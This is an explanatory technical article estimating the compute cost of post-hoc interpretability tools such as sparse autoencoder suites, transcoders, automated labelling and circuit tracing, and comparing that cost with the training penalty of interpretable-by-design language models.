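# Counting the compute spent on interpreting models after training when judging interpretable designs

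## What is compared with what, and in which units?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights, called parameters, until the predictions are good. Anyone with access to the model can look up every parameter and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe how a model works internally in terms people can follow.

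In post-hoc interpretation, researchers analyse a model that was trained without any constraint meant to make it understandable. To make a model interpretable by design, they train it with such a constraint, in either the architecture or the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

An interpretability constraint usually leaves a model less capable than its training compute could have made it, so its builders need extra training compute to match an unconstrained model. People who analyse an unconstrained model use compute later, on the tools they need to interpret it. The usual comparison counts the extra training but leaves out the tools. Whether the tools should be included depends partly on how large the two amounts of compute are, so both have to be measured in a common unit.

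### Two routes, with an example of each

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey interpretable designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a method intrinsic, or interpretable by design, if it meets a criterion they term causal necessity. Its readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A tool fitted to a finished model does not meet this criterion, because the model runs just as well without it. Some designs preserve performance by letting part of the information bypass the readable parts through a side channel. The survey still classes these designs as intrinsic, but with reduced fidelity.

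In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an example of post-hoc interpretation, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of patterns of activity from the finished Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, one of these patterns appears when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek, or is a picture of the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that turning the pattern up made the model's answers start to focus on the bridge. This is decent evidence that the pattern plays some part in producing the answers rather than merely accompanying them.

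In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to few others. The researchers then looked for the part of one model that determines whether a string of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and reduced it to 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that marks the presence of a quotation mark and one whose sign gives its type. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the closing mark belongs. This circuit is enough to do the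 task almost perfectly. Sparsity made the circuit small enough to read, but the team still spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

One of their experiments falls between interpretable design and post-hoc interpretation. They started with an ordinary dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and trained a sparse model to follow its computations, using learned maps called bridges to translate between the two. The compute spent on the sparse model counts as post-hoc interpretation because the object of study is the dense model, which was trained without any constraint.

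### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpreting a model after training needs special tools because single neurons make poor units of analysis. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a particular combination of many neurons, called a direction, and these directions overlap. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* breaks one layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 such directions.

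The tool they used, and the one behind the Golden Gate example, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). To train one, researchers run the finished model on a large body of text and record its activations at one site in the network, that is, the list of n numbers that the site produces at each token. Call one such list x. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the SAE by two equations, which look like this with z as the name for the intermediate result:

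z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The result, z, is a list of M numbers, where M is much larger than n. The second equation is the decoder. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of M directions, and z gives the amount of each direction to add when rebuilding x as x̂. Lieberum and colleagues call each dictionary entry a latent, to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the concepts that the model is supposed to contain. A latent may or may not match a human concept.

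Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second counts the nonzero entries of z. Without the second term, an SAE with so many latents could copy its input perfectly without explaining it. λ sets how much accuracy training gives up to have fewer latents active at once. A person may be able to understand a sparse description of an activation, such as "these forty directions, in these amounts".

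The reconstruction is not exact in practice, and researchers measure how much this matters by splicing. During a forward pass (one run of the model over some text), they replace x with x̂ and run the remaining layers on x̂. The model's loss rises, and how much it rises indicates how much of what the model uses is missing from the dictionary.

A single SAE covers one site. Following a computation through the whole network requires a set of them, called an SAE suite, which can take a lot of compute to train. Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs.

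A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and judged them at least on a par with SAEs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends transcoders to anyone training more than one dictionary on a model. This is partly because SAEs at neighbouring layers of the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) learn very similar directions, which wastes compute.

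### Counting operations

The unit of compute here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the approximation that most later papers use. When a transformer with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

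training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference, the running of a finished model, needs only the forward pass and so costs about 2N per token.

*UberWeb*, a 2026 paper on training data, applies the training rule to a list of open models. It estimates about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N is the number of active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token, so N is 13 billion.

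The same arithmetic applies to an SAE. Its two matrices hold about 2nM weights in total, so training takes about 12nM FLOP per token. Producing the activations requires a forward pass of the model under study, which takes another 2N FLOP per token.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations for three Llama 2 models in detail and got 1.12 to 1.20 times the 6ND estimate. Most of this error cancels in a ratio between two similar transformers. It doesn't cancel when SAE training compute is divided by transformer training compute, because an SAE contains no attention layers and its own count is close to exact. The undercount then makes the SAE's share look 12 to 20% larger than it is. That seems tolerable, since most published information about compute use in this area is much coarser.

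### From a gap in loss to a multiple of compute

Researchers who build an interpretable model rarely also train a plain model (an ordinary dense model trained only for capability) that matches it exactly. They typically have two models trained with similar compute, one of which predicts text slightly worse, meaning that it has a higher cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

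Turning a gap in loss into compute requires knowing how fast plain models improve as their compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that over a wide range the loss L falls as a power of the compute C:

L = aC^(−α)

where a and α are constants fitted to data. Suppose that an interpretable model and a plain one each used the same compute, and that the interpretable model's loss came out higher by a factor r, so that r = 1.01 for a gap of 1%. A plain model could have reached that poorer loss on a smaller budget. According to the law, its loss rises by the factor r when its compute shrinks by the factor r^(1/α). So the interpretable model used r^(1/α) times the compute that a plain model needs for the same result.

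Because the exponent is small, the multiplier is surprisingly large. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained plain next-token predictors across three orders of magnitude of compute and fitted an α of 0.060. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.050. The conversion below uses these two values.

| Loss higher by | Compute multiple, α = 0.060 | Compute multiple, α = 0.050 |
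|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 2% | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 2.26 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 4.90 | 6.73 |

A 1% error in the measured loss therefore causes an error of nearly 20% in the compute. For large gaps, the choice of exponent matters about as much as the measurement.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the law with an added constant, a floor below which the loss cannot fall however much compute is used. It also warns that the slope differs between regimes, so a fit holds only locally. Close to the floor, each further percent reduction in loss takes more compute than the table suggests. Madsen and colleagues had a similar problem when they extrapolated from their small interpretable models to one with 8 billion parameters. The pure power law predicted a loss of about 2.25 and the version with a floor predicted 2.61, but the trained model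 reached 2.72. They attribute part of the error to their smallest models, in which the interpretability machinery outweighs the rest of the network and makes the curve look too steep. The conversion is safest for small gaps and within the range of compute used to fit the curve.

It also assumes that each model's compute was divided sensibly between parameters and tokens, because the law describes the best loss achievable with a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted that developers tend to use smaller models than this optimum and train them for longer. The two losses must also be the same kind of quantity. Madsen and colleagues also work with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, and whose reported loss is only a bound on the true value. They therefore compare each interpretable model with a plain model of the same type.

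### Two baselines

The design penalty, k, is the compute needed to train an interpretable design divided by the compute needed to train a plain model of equal capability. A k of 1 would mean that interpretability added no training compute, and a k of 3 that it tripled the compute needed.

Papers usually compare a new design with a plain model and count only the compute needed to build and run the plain model. According to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of dense models of comparable capability. Madsen and colleagues compare each of their interpretable models with the same network without the interpretable component. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows much the same practice outside interpretability, using the ordinary next-token predictor as the reference curve for its diffusion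 designs. None of these comparisons includes compute spent on interpreting the plain model, either because nobody has interpreted it or because that compute is reported elsewhere.

The alternative is to compare the interpretable design with a plain model plus the post-hoc interpretation of that model. The interpretation share, f, is the compute spent on this interpretation divided by the compute spent on the plain model's pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. If a laboratory spends a tenth as much compute on SAEs as on pretraining, f is 0.1. Adding the interpretation compute to the plain model's total changes the penalty from k to k / (1 + f). This formula leaves out inference, which needs a separate calculation because any extra compute recurs with every token the model processes.

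Both quantities can vary for a single method. The value of k can change with the size of the models and the capability level at which they are matched. The value of f depends on how much of the model someone wants to interpret. For the same model, one SAE at a middle layer and a suite that covers every layer give very different shares. Neither quantity includes researchers' time, which isn't measured in FLOPs.

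## How much compute did the large sparse autoencoder suites take?

Groups that release SAEs seldom publish the compute they used, so readers usually have to work out f from dictionary sizes and token counts. The main exception is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024 with a figure for its compute. Its technical paper also lists the SAEs in enough detail for outsiders to calculate the total independently.

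### What Gemma Scope contains

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). The sites were the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately) and the residual stream after the MLP. Every site got a narrow dictionary of about 16,000 latents and a wider one, with about 65,000 latents on the 2B model and 131,000 on the 9B.

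The rest of the suite covers the models less completely. At one middle layer of each model, the team trained residual-stream SAEs at a range of widths up to 524,000 latents, so that researchers could study how dictionaries change with size. They also trained dictionaries of about a million latents at three layers of each model. The 27B model has SAEs at only three layers, as does the instruction-tuned 9B, which was further trained to follow users' requests. The suite also includes one set of transcoders, on the 2B model. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion.

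The 400-odd SAEs in this main release together have more than 30 million latents. But the team trained several SAEs for each combination of model, layer, site and width, each with a different sparsity coefficient λ, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs. The paper's list adds up to 431 SAEs and 26 transcoders, so each entry has about five sparsity settings on average.

### Two published shares of the same total

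When they announced the suite, Lieberum and colleagues said it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. In the technical paper, they instead wrote that they had used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Neither statement gives a FLOP count, but we can estimate one with the 6ND rule.

Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Fifteen percent of that is 6.5 × 10²². OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Both shares therefore give a total of roughly 6 to 7 × 10²² FLOP. This match shows that the 15% isn't a slip, but it isn't independent confirmation, since both shares presumably come from the same internal count.

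### Rebuilding the total from the list of SAEs

Adding up the individual SAEs gives a better check. The result is a reconstruction, not a figure that DeepMind has published.

Training an SAE with M latents on T activations of width n takes 12nMT FLOP, at 12nM FLOP per token. The paper's list gives M and T. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a similar suite for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, tabulates the ratio of latents to activation width for Gemma Scope. Dividing the dictionary sizes by those ratios gives values for n of about 2,300 and 3,580, which match Gemma 2's widths of 2,304 (for the 2B model) and 3,584 (for the 9B). The attention site has a slightly different width, but using one value for all three sites changes the total by only a few percent.

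For a 131,072-latent SAE on the 9B model, the formula gives

12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Timing data in the paper support this. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed one batch for an SAE of this size in 45 milliseconds, at 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. A batch is 4,096 activations, which takes 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP by the formula. Together, these figures imply a peak of about 126 trillion operations per second per chip, close to Google's published figure of 123 trillion. At this rate, training one SAE takes the eight chips about a day.

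The table shows the formula's estimate for each entry in the list, in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Every estimate assumes five sparsity settings, although the true number may vary between entries.

| Part of Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 16K latents, every layer and site | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 65K (2B) or 131K (9B) latents, every layer and site | 1.13 | 5.68 |
| About 1M latents, three layers | 1.39 | 2.16 |
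| Other widths at one layer, and transcoders | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| **All of these, one sparsity setting** | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| **All of these, five sparsity settings** | 14.6 | 42.5 |
| Pretraining of the model (6ND) | 31 | 432 |
| Interpretation share, f | 47% | 10% |

The SAEs for the 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B add 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, bringing the total to about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth below the published figure. Unreleased runs or a slightly larger number of sparsity settings could explain the gap. But it is too small to include much compute for failed runs and preliminary experiments, so the 15% probably covers little more than the finished SAEs.

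Training one 131K-latent SAE at each of the 9B model's 126 sites takes about 7.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, 13 times what training the model itself takes. But the SAEs are trained on only 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the model's 8 trillion, so the suite takes 1.3% of the compute used in pretraining. The number of tokens used to train an SAE therefore affects f as much as the size of its dictionary does.

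### What lies behind the 15%

The published 15% share divides the compute for SAEs on three model sizes by the pretraining compute of only one of them. For the two models with full coverage, the SAEs took about 10% as much compute as pretraining for the 9B model and nearly half as much for the 2B model. The 9B model's share is lower because its pretraining took 14 times as much compute as the 2B model's, while its SAEs took only three times as much. These shares are probably slightly too high, because the 6ND rule undercounts pretraining compute.

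The 15% also leaves out the compute for generating distillation labels. In distillation, a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, its teacher, assigns to each possible next token. Getting those probabilities requires running the teacher over the training text. DeepMind's announcement doesn't give the teacher's size. A forward pass takes a third as much compute per parameter as training does, so a teacher with three times as many parameters as the 9B model would use as much compute making labels as the 9B model used to learn from them. In that case, counting the label compute would halve the share, to about 7.5%. Whether to count it depends on whether the developer would have generated the labels anyway for another model.

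The sparsity sweep matters more. If there are five settings for each entry, four fifths of the compute goes to alternative versions of the same dictionaries. With one setting, the share falls to about 2% for the 9B model and 9% for the 2B. The share for one setting seems closer to a like-for-like comparison, at least for a developer who wants one good description of one model, because the pretraining figure leaves out the trial runs before the final training run. There is still a case for counting the whole sweep, since nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most useful description, and outside researchers benefit from having a choice.

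Dictionary width has an even larger effect. Training 16K-latent SAEs for every layer and site of the 9B model, at one sparsity setting, takes about 0.08% of pretraining compute. On the 2B model, the three SAEs with a million latents each take nearly half of the total SAE training compute at one sparsity setting, more than all 78 of the 65K-latent SAEs combined.

### Collecting and storing the activations

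Collecting activations adds almost nothing to the total, because one forward pass produces them for every layer and site. Running the 9B model over 16 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for its SAEs.

This saving depends on keeping the activations. If the team had run the 9B model again for each of its roughly 1,300 SAEs, it would have processed about 8 trillion tokens, as many as in the model's pretraining. Forward passes over that much text take a third of the pretraining compute, more than three times what training the SAEs took. Stopping each pass at the layer under study would save about half of the forward-pass compute.

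Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk, about 20 pebibytes in all. (A pebibyte is about 1.126 × 10¹⁵ bytes.) One site at one layer of the 9B model takes up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, since each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers at four bytes each. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once. They also wanted to be able to vary sparsity and retrain SAEs at will. They would have preferred to generate activations during training if they had known in advance exactly which SAEs they wanted, or if disk space had been limited.

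The stored data must also be read quickly. An SAE has so few layers that each training step is short, so a single SAE on the 9B model needs more than 1 gibibyte of data per second to keep its chips busy. The team built shared servers so that several training jobs at the same site could use one stream of data. None of this is included in f, which counts only FLOP. A developer without 20 pebibytes of fast storage would have to buy it, accept a smaller suite or spend more compute on forward passes.

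### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger suite for Gemma 3, a family of models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. The storage is about five times that of the first suite.

Coverage is much more uniform in Gemma Scope 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each layer of each model has SAEs at three sites, in two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and with two sparsity targets. Each layer also has transcoders in two variants. Both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model size have this full set. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so the suite has about 7,500 dictionaries. That count excludes a fuller sweep at four depths of each model, where residual-stream SAEs have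 up to a million latents.

The suite also has dictionaries that span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so it can represent a concept that the model carries through many layers. Each pair of layers that a latent can connect needs its own set of decoder weights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that the naive compute therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this to roughly linear growth with software that skips inactive latents, and they started the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. They still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. The larger models got crosscoders, which here cover just four layers at a time.

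McDougall and colleagues don't give a compute share for the suite, and it can't be calculated from the parameter total alone. Training a dictionary without any shortcuts takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a trillion parameters would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for every billion tokens. Estimating the total also requires the number of tokens used for each kind of dictionary. That number probably varies, because the SAEs for instruction-tuned models are fine-tuned copies of those for the base models. Fine-tuning makes sense because the first suite's base-model SAEs already worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned 9B model as SAEs trained on it directly, judging by how much the loss rose when they were spliced in.

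It's also unclear which parameters DeepMind counted. One 262K-latent SAE at every site and layer of the five base models would give about a trillion parameters, and including the other widths, sparsity targets and model versions would bring the total to several trillion. The first suite's count is ambiguous too. Its stated "hundreds of billions" of parameters fits one sparsity setting, which has about 220 billion, but all five settings together would exceed a trillion. Comparing the two suites' totals could therefore badly misstate the growth in compute.

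### Suites from other groups

In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To help others replicate the work, they estimated how much compute the same method would need on Gemma 2. For the 2B model, with 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens, the estimate was 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100. For the 9B model, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, it was 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,844 hours.

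Anthropic's estimates agree with a simple extension of the SAE formula. A cross-layer transcoder with F latents across L layers has nF encoder weights and about L/2 times as many decoder weights, because an average latent writes to about half the layers. Training therefore takes 6nF(1 + L/2) FLOP per token, which gives totals of 3.9 × 10²⁰ and 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the two cases. Anthropic's own figures are 1.2% and 1.6% of pretraining compute. For the 9B model, this is a little less than Gemma Scope took at one sparsity setting, but the transcoder replaces only the MLPs, while Gemma Scope also covers the attention outputs and the residual stream.

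Two groups released suites for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, call SAE training computationally expensive and give most of the formula's inputs, but not a FLOP total. On Qwen3-1.7B, they trained SAEs at three sites in each of 28 layers, with two widths and two sparsity levels, on a 9-billion-token training set. If each SAE went through that set once, the suite took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 0.8% of pretraining compute, assuming the 1.7B model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was.

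*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven models, but only the residual stream. It describes the training text as a sample of in-house pretraining data and gives no token count. If each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most of Gemma Scope's were, training the 65K-latent SAEs for Qwen3-8B at two sparsity settings would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, only 0.1% of the model's pretraining compute. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models that activate about 3 billion parameters per token. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, training the 48 widest SAEs takes about eight times as much compute per token as training the model.

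At the small end, *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained 36 SAEs on each of several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one for each combination of six layers and six sparsity settings. It used only 150 million tokens. If each weight takes four bytes, the file sizes imply that each SAE for LLaMA-3-8B has about 134 million weights. Training all 36 would then take about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The project used a single H100 for that model. One forward pass over the text to collect activations takes more than half as much compute as training the SAEs, so it is no longer negligible at this scale.

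The table compares these suites. Its compute figures are reconstructions, except in the two cross-layer rows. Rows marked "assumed" use Gemma Scope's usual token count.

| Model | Tools | SAE or transcoder training tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 4–16 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 4–16 billion | 4.3 × 10²² | 10% |
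| Gemma 2 9B | Cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Llama Scope* | 8 billion (assumed) | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SAEs by He and colleagues | 9 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | *Qwen-Scope* | 8 billion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
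| LLaMA-3-8B | *DLM-Scope* | 0.15 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0006% |

Gemma Scope is the outlier, partly because DeepMind did more SAE training, including five sparsity settings and million-latent dictionaries. The models' pretraining also differed. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion, and longer pretraining lowers f even if the SAEs stay the same. As an estimate for typical current suites, 15% is probably too high by a factor of ten or more.

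The share of compute spent on sparse autoencoders is hardest to judge for the largest commercial models, because neither the autoencoder compute nor the pretraining compute is public. *Llama Scope* lists dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4, each at a single layer, but the developers have not published the activation widths. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku covers every layer, and Ameisen and colleagues report up to 30 million latents and about 16 billion training tokens for the largest run. That is six times the latents and over five times the tokens in their estimate for Gemma 2 9B. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as that model, which is an assumption, the run would have taken about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times the compute for all of Gemma Scope. Without knowing Haiku's pretraining compute, we can't tell whether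 that would be a large or trivial share of it.

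## What other costs does interpretation after training carry, and how do they grow with the model?

A newly trained SAE is a list of numbered directions. Someone still has to work out what each direction stands for and how the directions combine to produce an answer. Monitoring a deployed model with an SAE also requires running the SAE alongside the model. The shares in the previous section, such as the 10% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, include none of this.

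Most of the examples below use the same set of dictionaries so that the numbers are comparable. The set contains 126 SAEs, which cover every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B at one sparsity setting. Each SAE has 131,072 latents, for a total of 16.5 million. Training them took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3% of the model's pretraining compute.

### Labelling the latents

A person who spent one minute on each of those latents would need about 140 working years, so researchers have language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they then show a second model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and ask it for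 a short description of what the excerpts share.

The compute for this is the number of latents, times the tokens read per latent, times the labeller's FLOP per token. The excerpts come to 1,280 tokens per latent, and a forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token:

(16.5 × 10⁶) × 1,280 × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about half the compute used to train the SAEs, and it is an underestimate because it leaves out the instructions in the prompt and the label itself. The dollar cost is small. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 per million latents, which would be $3,300 for this set. At the token price implied by their other estimates, the excerpts alone would cost about $440 per million latents, so the $200 figure is only a rough guide.

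Labels can be wrong, and checking them takes far more compute than writing them. In detection, a language model receives the label and 100 passages and picks out the passages that activate the latent. Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they are the right ones. In simulation, an older method, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, either in one pass or one token at a time. The table applies Paulo and colleagues' token counts to the 16.5 million latents, using the 70B model throughout. The last column assumes caching, which means the scorer processes the repeated parts of its prompts only once and reuses the result.

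| Step | Tokens per latent | Share of pretraining | Share with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a label | 1,280 | 0.7% | – |
| Detection | 17,200 | 9% | 3% |
| Fuzzing | 19,800 | 11% | 3% |
| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | 56% | 9% |
| Simulation, token by token | 543,600 | 290% | 50% |

Even the checks that need less compute take more than training the SAEs did. In a smaller project, scoring explanations also cost more than generating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 on explanations for 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B and $45 on scoring them. At that rate, labelling a million latents would cost over $9,000 before any scoring, far above the $200 estimate. The choice of language model for the labelling may explain much of the gap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scores for 100,000 latents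 cost $588 with Llama 70B and $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Few projects need to check every label, though. Scoring 1% of the latents is enough to estimate how good a dictionary's labels are on average, and it cuts the compute a hundredfold. But a good average doesn't show whether a particular latent's label is right, so anyone who relies on that latent has to check its label separately. A cheaper check is to match labels to passages with a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors that can be compared. This costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human judgements, against 0.69 for fuzzing.

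Better labels may take even more compute. *SAGE* (2025) replaces the single description with an agent that proposes several explanations, then tests and refines them over several turns, and every turn uses additional tokens. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating labels, suggests that large dictionaries may need more precise labels because they divide concepts more finely. A slightly wrong description might still activate a latent in a small SAE but miss the corresponding one in a large SAE. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since larger SAEs got higher scores in their tests.

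Labelling may take less compute if the model under study labels its own latents, as Paulo and colleagues note. Researchers insert a latent's direction into the model's activations at a placeholder word and ask the model what the word means. If the prompt and answer together take 50 tokens, a 9B model needs about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per label, 200 times less than a 70B labeller needs to read 1,280 tokens. Researchers would still need to check the labels.

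### Tracing circuits

Labels describe latents one at a time. To find out how a model reached a particular answer, researchers look for the circuit, meaning the latents that mattered and the connections between them. They can test a connection directly by changing one latent, running the model again and checking whether another latent changes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) identifies these repeated interventions as the part that takes the most compute, because each candidate connection needs its own.

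In Gemma 2 9B, a forward pass over a 100-token prompt takes 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each have 17 billion possible connections between them. Testing all of these connections, with one forward pass each, would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP for a single prompt and a single pair of sites, or 7% of the compute used in pretraining.

Nobody has to do this, because most latents are inactive at any given token. If 60 are active at each site, each pair of sites has 3,600 candidate connections at one token position. Testing these for every pair among the 126 sites takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per prompt, so 85 prompts would use 1% of pretraining compute. Gradients reduce the compute much further. One backward pass from a latent approximates the effect of every earlier latent on it, which lowers the total to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per prompt, so reaching 1% of pretraining compute takes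 around 160,000 prompts. The approximation can be poor where the model's response is strongly nonlinear, so researchers usually confirm the important connections with real interventions.

Another approach trains an adjustable gate for every candidate connection and keeps the connections whose gates stay open. *Scalable Circuit Learning* points out that the number of gates grows with the square of the dictionary size. A dictionary ten times as large needs a hundred times as many gates.

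### Analysts' hours

People still have to read the circuits. The OpenAI team that trained weight-sparse transformers spent about a researcher-day on each circuit, even though the models were designed to be easy to read. Reading circuits in ordinary models presumably takes at least as long.

The hours researchers spend on interpretation aren't counted in f, but they may well be the largest cost in money. Anthropic estimated that its cross-layer transcoder method would need 3,844 hours on one H100 for Gemma 2 9B. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $11,500, probably less than it costs a large AI company to employ one researcher for a month. The amount of researchers' work also depends on how many behaviours someone wants to explain, which has no obvious limit.

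### Running dictionaries beside a deployed model

Monitoring a model requires only the SAE's encoder, which takes 2nM FLOP per token. For one 131K-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, this is about 5% of the model's own compute per token. Running all 126 encoders at that width would take 6.6 times as much compute as running the model, or 0.8 times as much with 16K-latent SAEs.

Training happens only once, but the encoders use compute on every token the deployed model processes. Training an SAE takes 12nM FLOP per token, six times as much as encoding. The encoders therefore match the compute used to train the SAEs after the deployed model has processed six times as many tokens as the SAEs were trained on. Here that is 48 billion tokens, which a widely used commercial model probably processes within days.

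A developer can reduce this compute by monitoring only a few layers or encoding only a sample of the traffic. Someone who wants the dictionaries for research rather than monitoring doesn't spend it at all. It therefore belongs in the separate calculation for inference, not in f.

### Does the interpretation share rise or fall with model size?

Larger models have more layers, wider activations and probably more concepts to find. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, the resources this takes can restrict SAEs to some layers or some models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the resources needed to train SAEs as an open problem. Part of the reason is that an SAE can have more parameters than the model it decomposes, as *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) points out when proposing a less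 resource-intensive alternative. For example, each of Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion weights, while the model has 2.6 billion.

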